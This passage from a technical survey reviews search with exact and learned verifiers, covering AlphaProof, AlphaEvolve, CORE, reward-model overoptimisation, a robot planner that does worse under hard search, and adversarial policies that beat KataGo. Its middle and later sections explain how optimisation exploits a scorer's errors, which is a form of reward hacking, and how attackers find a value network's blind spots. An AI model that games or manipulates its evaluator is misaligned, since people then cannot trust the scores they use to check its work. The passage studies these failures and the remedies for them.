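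Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepMind's AlphaProof treats Lean much like a board game. The position is the current set of facts and goals, and a move is a tactic. The game ends when the proof is complete or the compute runs out. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so the shortest proof earns the highest return.

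Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals that all need proof. AlphaProof then counts only the longest branch when it computes the return. Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals, one that needs nine tactics and one that needs a single tactic. The return is −10, counting one tactic for the split and nine for the longer branch. If a different split leaves two subgoals that need five tactics each, the return is −6. Both proofs contain 11 tactics, but the second gets the better return, which encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

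The network is a 3-billion-parameter transformer that takes Lean's description of the position as input. Its policy proposes six tactics at a time, and its value function estimates the return, in effect predicting how many tactics the longest branch still needs. The search uses nearly the same selection rule as AlphaZero. It converts an estimate of T remaining tactics into Q = 0.99^(T − 1), so a goal one tactic from completion gets 1 and a goal 70 tactics away gets about 0.5.

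Hubert and colleagues adapted the search to proofs in three ways.

- The tree has two kinds of node. At an OR node, one successful tactic is enough, so the search favors tactics that seem to leave the least work. At an AND node, every subgoal needs a proof, so the search favors the one that looks hardest. If that subgoal turns out to be impossible, effort on the others would be wasted.
- The search samples more tactics at nodes it visits often. DeepSeek's tree search capped the number of continuations at each node and got stuck. In AlphaProof, a useful step that the policy missed at first can still enter the tree later.
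- AlphaProof keeps one tree for the whole attempt. AlphaZero has to choose a move and live with it, but trying a tactic in Lean has no lasting consequences.

A mathematical system needs many problems to practice on, whereas a board game always starts from the same position. DeepMind used a Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, often with several versions of the same problem. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the model's first translation was correct 60% of the time. A mistranslated problem can still be useful practice because it is a formal statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

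The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. In the main reinforcement learning phase, AlphaProof attempted to prove or disprove the translated statements, concentrating on new problems and those it solved only some of the time. Only proofs and disproofs that passed Lean's check became training data. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 more TPU-days.

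The learned network and Lean settle different questions:

| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Which tactics are worth trying? | The policy |
| Which branch gets the next simulation? | The policy, the value function and the visit counts |
| Does a tactic work, and which goals remain? | Lean |
| Is the finished proof valid? | Lean's kernel |
| Which attempts become training data? | Lean's kernel |
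| Does the Lean statement match the original problem? | Human experts, or the translator during training |

AlphaProof wastes simulations if its value function overrates a hopeless goal, and it may fail to find a proof if the function underrates a promising one. Neither error can make it accept a false proof if the kernel is sound. Best-of-N with a reward model, by contrast, returns the overrated answer.

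### What more search bought

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for university students. The table shows the share it solved at different compute budgets. The results by subject come from their supplement.

| Average compute per problem | IMO, all | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
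| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing compute 360-fold, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, added 10.5 points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems, a little over one point per doubling. False positives never lower accuracy, as they can with weak tests, but the gains take a lot of compute.

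The results in the last two rows come from what Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. For each difficult problem, Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants in Lean, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then runs its training loop on the problem and its variants, with Lean checking every proof. Learning to prove the easier variants can teach the network techniques it needs for the original problem.

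With 500 TPU-days per problem, this added about 15 points on the IMO set and 17 on the Putnam set compared with a search using 12 TPU-hours per problem, but it also used 1,000 times as much compute. At that rate, the 258 IMO problems come to 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training phase. The comparison included no larger search, so the results don't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of extra compute.

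An exact check can reject wrong steps, but search still depends on the policy to propose the right ones. Lean checks combinatorics proofs as reliably as algebra proofs, yet 360 times more search added only 2.3 points in combinatorics, compared with 22.7 in number theory. The training data may be one cause, since the translator got 81% of the algebra problems in its test right but only 33% of the combinatorics problems.

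At the 2024 IMO, the same check helped AlphaProof sort through unreliable guesses. Several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. With up to ten minutes of search per candidate, AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% of those to another. On the contest's hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved, it disproved just 7% of them, but it later proved the correct answer.

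### Search with a programmed evaluator

Many practical problems ask for a good solution instead of a proof, such as a shorter delivery route or a faster program. AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, searches for such solutions with a scoring program that a person writes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its loop:

1. Pick a parent program and some other earlier programs from a database.
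2. Put them, with their scores, into a prompt for a language model.
3. Have the model write a change to the parent program.
4. Run the changed program and score the result with the evaluator.
5. Store the program and its score in the database, and repeat.

For a problem about networks of points, the evaluator might check that a network contains no triangles and then return its number of connections. This score also shows which failed attempts came close, so AlphaEvolve can work without a learned value function. AlphaProof needs one because Lean can confirm that a proof is finished but can't measure how close an unfinished proof is to success.

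Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting over a method from 1969. Google used it to schedule its data centers and train its language models more efficiently. Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, reports that the system is now generally available on Google Cloud and suggests applications such as chip design and delivery networks.

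Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, extended the mathematical tests to 67 problems. They often had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a solution, and gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow language model call could then lead to millions of quick checks. On one simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but still beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate solutions.

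AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of the problems and improved on several, but it sometimes failed when the score gave no gradual path to a better solution. A correct evaluator may therefore not be enough if it guides the search too little. A good score on the examples tested also doesn't prove a general formula is right. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's construction to Gemini Deep Think, which wrote a proof that AlphaProof then turned into a form Lean could verify.

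### Using the reason for a failure

A checker can sometimes explain why a candidate failed. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose CORE, a method for language models that uses these explanations to decide where to resume a search.

Their example is a puzzle in which the player combines the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6 with arithmetic to make 24. Suppose the model starts with 1 + 3 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 6. It then adds 4 and 6 to get 10, and adds the remaining 4 to get 14. An exhaustive check shows that no combination of 4, 4 and 6 makes 24, so the first step was the mistake. An ordinary search would go back one step and try something else, but CORE returns directly to the first step and never tries 1 + 3 again. The model can then calculate 3/4, then 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and finally 6/(1/4) = 24.

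Song and colleagues use the term "conflict core" for the set of decisions responsible for a failure. The checker must establish that no valid solution contains all the decisions in the core. CORE then jumps back to the latest decision in the core, skips everything between it and the failure, and rejects any later candidate that repeats the combination. If every core is correct and the model eventually proposes every legal step, a search with finitely many choices and no budget limit will find a solution whenever one exists, but a real language model may never propose some legal steps.

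Song and colleagues first tested CORE on coloring networks so that connected points get different colors. On networks of 30 points, CORE needed a median of 134.5 checks, compared with 223.5 for a search that backtracked one step at a time. On the smallest networks, which needed little backtracking, the difference was only 3%.

Song and colleagues then compared CORE with Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that searches over partial solutions written by a language model. The test covered five sets of mathematics, planning and programming tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, CORE solved an average of 75.9% of problems using 10.9 checks per problem, while Tree of Thoughts solved 72.5% using 18.6. With a newer model of similar size, CORE solved 84.2% and Tree of Thoughts solved 81.8%. They did not measure how long either method took, and they leave an audit of the conflict cores to later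 work.

When CORE treated uncertified guesses about the cause of a failure as hints, its success rate fell only to 74.9%, though it needed 14.3 checks. This complicates the sceptical view, since a learned guess of this kind can evidently be useful as long as it doesn't permanently rule anything out. The result fits a design in which learned components guide the search and reliable checks decide what to discard for good.

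### Tasks without a check, and checks that leave things out

The most obvious objection is that most valuable tasks have no exact check. *AlphaEvolve* leaves out tasks that need manual experiments, which excludes much of laboratory science. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists proofs, code and compiler optimization as examples of work that suits this approach. Even in mathematics, Lean can be used to verify a theorem but not to determine whether it was worth proving, and Hubert and colleagues regard mathematical taste as an open research question.

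Sceptics can accept all of this, because they are arguing about where large searches will work and do not need them to work everywhere. The objection is a stronger argument against the idea that search with exact checks could lead to generally capable AI. Language models also found the gold-medal Olympiad proofs of 2025 without a formal checker, though people had to grade them.

An exact check may also test the wrong thing. Suppose an evaluator for delivery routes measures distance and checks that every parcel arrives, but ignores drivers' working hours. A thorough search may then find a short route that no driver can legally complete. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what the system rewarded before it produced valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues likewise call the choice of verifier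 critical. In many of their problems, though, the goal already had a precise mathematical definition, and preparation took up to a few hours on average.

Translation into Lean carries the same risk, because a proof can be valid for a statement that differs from the intended question. At the 2024 IMO, the experts who translated the problems failed to state one combinatorics problem correctly within the first day. Exact checks therefore move some of the difficulty from judging answers to specifying the task. People can at least inspect a written specification before the search begins and reuse it for millions of candidates.

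### Can better learned verifiers replace exact checks?

Critics also expect learned verifiers to improve, and developers already train networks to judge proofs in ordinary language. The table of accepted answers partly supports this hope, because it shows that a learned verifier doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. With p = 0.1, reducing f from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the accuracy of accepted answers from 69% to 99%.

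But the verifier must be much more accurate on harder problems. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 99% accuracy requires an f of about 1 in 100,000. The formula also treats f as fixed. If the search exploits the verifier's errors, f could be much higher than the rate measured on ordinary answers.

A learned verifier can also handle the clear cases and leave the rest to a more reliable check. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a system with a "weak" verifier that takes few resources to run and a "strong" one that takes many, such as human inspection. Suppose the weak verifier's score is the true probability that an answer is correct, and that a strong check counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong decision as a loss of 10. Accepting an answer with a score of 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.5, so the system should accept it. At a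 score of 0.7, the expected loss from accepting is 3, so the system should use the strong check. The best rule is to accept above 0.9, reject below 0.1, and use the strong check in between.

Kiyani and colleagues identify two properties that make a weak verifier useful. It should be calibrated, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, and sharp, so that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. A verifier that gives every answer a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are correct, but its scores never make a strong check unnecessary.

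A large search may disturb this calibration, but Kiyani and colleagues also propose an algorithm that doesn't assume it. The algorithm occasionally sends even clear cases to the strong verifier and uses the results to adjust its thresholds. They prove that this keeps the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections close to chosen limits, even when the weak verifier is poor. The system may need the strong verifier more often when the weak one is worse, so the method can reduce the amount of reliable checking but can't eliminate it.

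## Do learned scorers stay reliable when search optimises against them?

In the formula for an imperfect checker, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts was fixed. That share can grow when a system returns the highest-scoring candidate, because the candidates its scorer overrates are the most likely to rank first.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose three answers each have a true value of 0, and a scorer's estimate of each is off by a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer has no bias, yet the highest of the three scores averages 0.85. With 16 answers the highest score averages about 1.8, and with 256 about 2.8. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect and shows that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than that estimate, even if every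 estimate is unbiased.

The optimiser's curse inflates the chosen answer's score, but it doesn't by itself make a larger search choose worse answers. Suppose that true quality and the scorer's error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean is then real. The best-scoring of 16 answers scores about 2.5 above the mean and is really about 1.25 better. The best-scoring of 256 scores about 4.0 above the mean and is really about 2.0 better, so the larger search finds a better answer even though its score is more inflated.

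True quality falls only if the scorer's errors get worse among the candidates that a large search finds. Learned scorers often have such errors because their training data covers only some of the inputs they may be given. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length, even in answers that are far too long.

Such errors can be very rare in ordinary use. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score. Best-of-16 returns such an answer about 1.6% of the time, best-of-256 about 23% of the time, and best-of-4,096 about 98% of the time. A test on a few hundred ordinary answers might miss the problem.

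### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern carefully in language models. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large one. They then optimised a language model's answers against the small reward models and checked the results with the large one.

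They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the returned answers had moved from the policy's ordinary answers. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if the search changes nothing and grows as the search favors answers that the policy rarely writes. For best-of-N it can be worked out by hand. An answer that scores higher than a share u of the policy's answers becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely. With N = 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely, while the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the returned answers gives

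KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The two sides are equal if no two answers tie. Gao and colleagues define the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence, so d is about 1.35 for N = 16 and 2.13 for N = 256. In their experiments, the true gain from best-of-N followed

gain = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gain grows at first, and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. The gain peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). The table shows this peak for α = 1 and two values of β, all invented.

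| N | Distance d | True gain, β = 0.30 | True gain, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 (peak) | 1.25 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 0.77 | 1.45 |
| 4,096 | 2.71 | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| about 180,000 | 3.33 | 0 | 1.67 (peak) |

With β = 0.30, the best choice is about 43 samples, and at 180,000 samples the system does no better than a single random answer. Halving β doubles the best gain and moves the peak to 180,000 samples. Because distance grows so slowly with N, a modest improvement in the scorer can justify a much larger search.

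Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to N = 60,000. β decreased smoothly and predictably as reward models got larger. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a policy with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion hardly moved the peak. The larger policy wrote better answers before optimisation and gained less from it, but exploited the reward model about as much.

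Reinforcement learning against the same reward models produced a similar rise and fall, described by the formula d(α − β ln d). It needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same effect, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes α partly to ordinary noise, as in the optimizer's curse, and β mostly to answers unlike the training data.

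Later experiments suggest that this pattern isn't specific to one training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits their results too. The exact formula is less certain than the general shape, since a quadratic in d fit those results about equally well.

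Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, true quality varies between answers with standard deviation σ, and a scorer learns from M comparisons. They prove that no method can gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is the smaller one, more search can help, and if the data term is smaller, the scorer does not contain enough information to support more search.

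Aouad and colleagues tested how the number of comparisons, M, affects scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 and tried best-of-N up to N = 8,192. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M. Under exact proportionality, this 500-fold increase in M would raise the gain by only about 40%. Growth proportional to ln M fit almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

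Both sets of experiments used a reward model in place of human judgement. The small scorers may share some of the reward model's errors, and the results can't show where that model differs from what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a scorer.

### A robot planner that did worse by searching harder

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, looked for the same effect in robot control. Their planner is a form of MPC called Model Predictive Path Integral control, or MPPI. At each step it takes the plan of a policy that imitates recorded behavior and creates 256 noisy variations of it, each 20 actions long. A scorer trained on preference labels rates them. The planner then averages the plans, giving each a weight proportional to

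exp(score / λ),

and executes the first action of the average. The temperature λ sets how hard the planner searches. If one plan scores 2 and another scores 1, the better one gets 1.4 times the weight at λ = 3, but at λ = 0.01 it gets practically all of it. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 gentle search and λ = 0.01 hard search.

The planner used the true simulator to predict the result of each plan, so the failures could not come from a faulty world model. A second planner scored plans with the true reward, which shows how much harm came from the search method itself. The table gives the true return, which is on a different scale for each task.

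| Task and labels | Imitating policy, no search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
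| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

On the cheetah task, harder search lowered the return from 480 to 262 with the learned scorer but raised it from 884 to 980 with the perfect one, so the learned scorer caused the drop. The hopper result is less clear, because harder search also lowered the return with the perfect scorer, from 575 to 396. The hopper often fell over after the end of the 20-step plan, so the planner could not take the fall into account.

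The scorer trained on human labels failed under hard search, even though it had the highest held-out accuracy in the study. One author made the labels by comparing 300 pairs of drawer recordings without knowing their true returns. The scorer correctly ordered 97% of the test pairs it had not trained on. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search but in none with hard search. In one recorded episode, the arm made its pulling motion about 10 cm short of the handle.

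On one task, opening a window, hard search raised the return at every label budget, from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. Small changes to the policy's plan did less damage on this task than on the others, and the scorer's choices gained more return than those changes lost. More labels also helped in some cases. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search raised the return on the drawer from 899 to 948, but it still lowered the return on the plate from 977 to 319.

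Within each task, the change in true return roughly followed the curve ad − bd², the same shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N. True return rose and then fell on the cheetah and hopper tasks, but fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks. The shared curve shape makes it more likely that overoptimisation is a general effect of choosing by an imperfect score.

### What the planner could have known

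Bakshi and Bose also derive a limit on how wrong the planner's expectations can be. Let e be the scorer's error on a plan, its score minus its true return in the same units. An error that is the same for every plan does no harm, because it doesn't change which plan wins. What matters is σ_e, the standard deviation of the error across the 256 plans. The search's distance s measures how unevenly the planner weights them:

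s = √( average of (wᵢ − 1)² ),

where wᵢ is plan i's weight divided by an equal share. With equal weights s is 0, and with all the weight on one of 256 plans it is about 16. This distance is the square root of a quantity called the χ² divergence, so it isn't the d of Gao and colleagues. The bound is

|true gain − gain according to the scores| ≤ σ_e · s.

The difference between the two gains is the average of (wᵢ − 1) times the error's deviation from its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the standard deviations of the weights and the errors. It reaches that bound if the scorer overrates each plan in exact proportion to its extra weight, wᵢ − 1.

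Suppose the scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the error spread is 0.5, and the planner divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring plans.

| Plans that share the weight | Gain according to the scores | Distance s | Largest possible error | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
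| Best 64 | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Best 16 | 1.95 | 3.87 | 1.94 | about 0 |
| Best one | 2.8 | 16.0 | 8.0 | about −5 |

Only a mild search guarantees a gain here. The top-scoring plan may well turn out fine, because real errors rarely follow the worst possible pattern, but the error's spread does not rule out a large loss. If the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no search can guarantee any gain. Bakshi and Bose prove that the best guarantee comes from moderate weights that satisfy λs = σ_e. These weights rise in proportion to the score and drop to zero below a cutoff.

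Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because it measures a different kind of comparison. The test pairs came from recorded behavior that varied widely, so many were easy to order. The planner chooses among 256 variations of one plan, which are much more alike. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals. The hopper scorer had a single-step correlation of only 0.08 on the labelled data, but a correlation of 0.66 on the proposals.

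Even very accurate human labels can leave out distinctions that a planner needs. In Bakshi and Bose's experiment, the labeller could not tell 55 of the 300 pairs apart. When they replaced the human labels with the true order for all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and removing 55 pairs at random did not change that result. When they kept the true order but removed the 55 pairs that the labeller had found too close to call, hard search never opened the drawer.

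These results are for simulated robots and small networks, and most average only 10 runs. The two authors supplied the human labels, which cover two tasks. The work is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, and the authors disclose that they used Claude for the code, derivations and writing, then reviewed everything. The central bound is easy to check by hand, but the experiments need replication. Hard search also lowered the return in two further tests, one where the planner used learned dynamics and one where a scorer judged camera images instead of exact positions, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one setup.

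### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

The robot scorers learned from at most 2,000 labels, which leaves open whether a much better scorer would be safe. KataGo, a Go program trained in the style of AlphaZero, has learned from an enormous number of games with exact results and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

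The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by leading it to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's value function estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it to beat several programs without a computer's help.

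The table shows how often attackers beat KataGo at different search budgets. The last two rows come from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, where Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against versions of KataGo that had practised against earlier attacks.

| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest network of 2022 | no search | 100% |
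| Same network | 4,096 | 97% |
| Same network | 1 million | 82% |
| Same network | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2024, after practice on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |

More search helped KataGo defend itself, but the attacker still won most games even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The win rates at the two largest search budgets come from only 50 games each.

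Search reduced the scorer's errors in KataGo but made them worse in the robot planner. This is probably because KataGo's search follows the exact rules and can reach positions where the ring is about to be captured, which its value function judges correctly. The robot planner and best-of-N have no similar way to correct their scorers. Deeper search can reduce a scorer's errors if it reaches states that are easier to judge, but choosing among more candidates with the same scorer can't.

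The attacks also show that good average performance is weak evidence of good worst-case performance. In Go, an attacker looks for positions that the value function misjudges, unlike an ordinary opponent. A search that optimises against a reward model may find similar errors even if nobody intends it to.

### Fixes that make the search more cautious

One remedy is to use several scorers and penalise plans on which they disagree. Bakshi and Bose trained five scorers on the same labels and rated each plan by its mean score minus the standard deviation. The next table compares this ensemble with other fixes under hard search, by true return and share of successful runs.

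| Method | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating policy, no search | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Hard search, no fix | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Cautious ensemble | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| χ² weights | 480 (5/10) | 211 (0/10) | 448 (7/10) |
| Calibrated search strength | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

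The ensemble worked well on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where hard search led the arm into places the training data did not cover and the scorers disagreed. It had almost no effect in the other two settings. Scorers trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

Another approach, regularisation, penalises the search for moving too far from the policy's ordinary behaviour. Gao and colleagues tried the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning and found that it acted like early stopping. Training ended closer to the starting policy, but the true reward at that distance was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that this could depend on their settings.

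Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical size. They propose InferenceTimePessimism, which also draws many answers but uses a χ² penalty to avoid giving too much weight to the rare answers with the highest scores. They prove that its quality doesn't decline as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while the new method's accuracy rose and then stayed level.

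The method cannot make up for a bad scorer, however. Huang and colleagues show that, in the worst case, every method falls short of the ideal policy by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²),

where ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the policy's ordinary answers and C measures how rarely the policy writes the good ones. If the ideal answers make up 1% of what the policy writes, C is 100. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the unavoidable loss is then 0.125. Unlimited sampling does not change this number, but a more accurate scorer or a better policy does.

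In the robot experiments, χ² weights made little difference when the temperature stayed very low. At the same distance from the policy's plans, they gave about the same true return as the standard weights, so they helped mainly when they kept the planner closer to those plans. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding for the KL penalty. The choice of search strength matters more than the form of the penalty.

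Calibration tries to choose that strength by measurement. In the procedure that Bakshi and Bose propose, someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and the share c on which the scorer agrees gives an estimate of its correlation with the truth,

ρ = sin(π(c − ½)).

The planner then assumes an error spread of √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores and picks the temperature that gives the best guarantee. If the scorer agrees on half of the pairs, which is chance level, ρ is 0 and the planner doesn't search at all. At 75% agreement, ρ is 0.71 and the assumed error spread is 71% of the score spread. At 90% agreement, it falls to 31%, so the planner can search much harder.

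When the rankings came from the true returns, this was the safest fix in the study. The robot succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. But its return was only 86% to 94% of what the imitating policy achieved without search, and with the human-label scorer it succeeded by not searching. On the hopper, the fix achieved a return of 539, compared with 502 for the imitating policy. On the window task, where hard search helped, it achieved only part of the gain because it was more cautious.

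A real robot would need people to supply the rankings, which weakens the safeguard. When the author who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened the drawer every time. People are unlikely to catch mistakes that the scorer learned from them. Correcting for the many pairs that the first author called ties also restored success in all 10 runs.

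### Learned uncertainty in tree search

A similar idea for language models is to train a network to predict when the scorer will be wrong. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* (2026) tests this in PRM-guided search. An uncertainty model estimates how reliable the PRM is at each step, and the search explores more continuations where the estimated reliability is low.

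The uncertainty model did well on held-out data, but this didn't improve the search. With ordinary instruction-tuned language models, the method only matched beam search. With models trained by outcome RL, it made results worse, and the damage increased with compute. The proposed explanation is that a hard search leads to reasoning unlike anything in the training data, where the uncertainty model fails for the same reason as the PRM. Similarly, the human-label drawer scorer's good results on held-out data didn't show that it would be reliable on the inputs the search would find.

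*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, also from 2026, reports success with its method. The method estimates uncertainty by running the PRM several times with random parts of the network switched off, and it trains a controller to divide the compute. The paper also proves that the losses of standard search grow in proportion to its length, while those of an uncertainty-aware search can grow more slowly. The two designs differ enough that both results could be right. The proof helps only if the uncertainty estimates stay accurate during the search, and the negative result is a reason to doubt that they do.

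### New labels where the search goes

The fixes so far try to limit the damage from the scorer's errors. Another option is to find the errors that the search exploits and correct them through training. Bakshi and Bose tested this on the drawer with the same total of 500 synthetic labels. They trained a scorer on 250 labeled pairs of recorded behavior, let the planner search against it, and used the other 250 labels on the planner's resulting behavior. Hard search with the retrained scorer achieved a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from recorded behavior.

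Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, with success in all 10 runs. This beat the imitating policy's 898 and roughly matched the result with 2,000 labels on recorded behavior. It was the only case on the drawer task where 500 labels made hard search better than no search. The test covers only one task, but it suggests that the source of the labels can matter as much as their number.

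Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their formula for reinforcement learning. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each stage, the true gain should increase by

β · d · ln k.

With β = 0.3 and d = 3, four stages would add about 1.25, and sixteen would add 2.5. Each stage adds less than the one before. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good in its own region as the first was in its region, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The calculation also leaves losses from ordinary noise unchanged.

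Go is a harder test of the same remedy because an attacker can respond to each repair. Wang and colleagues found that their original attacker stopped winning after KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng and colleagues then alternated attack and defense for nine rounds. With enough search, each new version of KataGo beat its training opponent in more than 95% of games, but a new attacker could still find a variation that worked. To a human player, the variations looked almost the same and were no harder to defend against, so KataGo seems to have learned particular examples of the ring rather than the general idea.

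Repair did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but in only 4% at 4,096. Training defenses against known attacks took relatively little computation, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, but nobody has shown this. They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, and an attacker adapted to it won 78% of games even at 65,536 simulations per move.

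New labels and larger scorers are the only fixes here that let a search keep growing and still improve its results. Penalties, ensembles and calibration mostly help the system stop at a better point, which is very valuable when the task would otherwise fail, as when a drawer never opens. Continued growth requires a steady supply of reliable judgments about whatever the search finds next. Aouad and colleagues measured slow growth using comparisons chosen in advance, so labels for what the search itself finds may help more than their curve suggests. An exact check can supply such labels cheaply for mathematics and code, but for most robot tasks and open-ended writing they have to come from people, who may share the scorer's mistakes.

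## Does step-by-step guided search beat independent sampling at equal cost?

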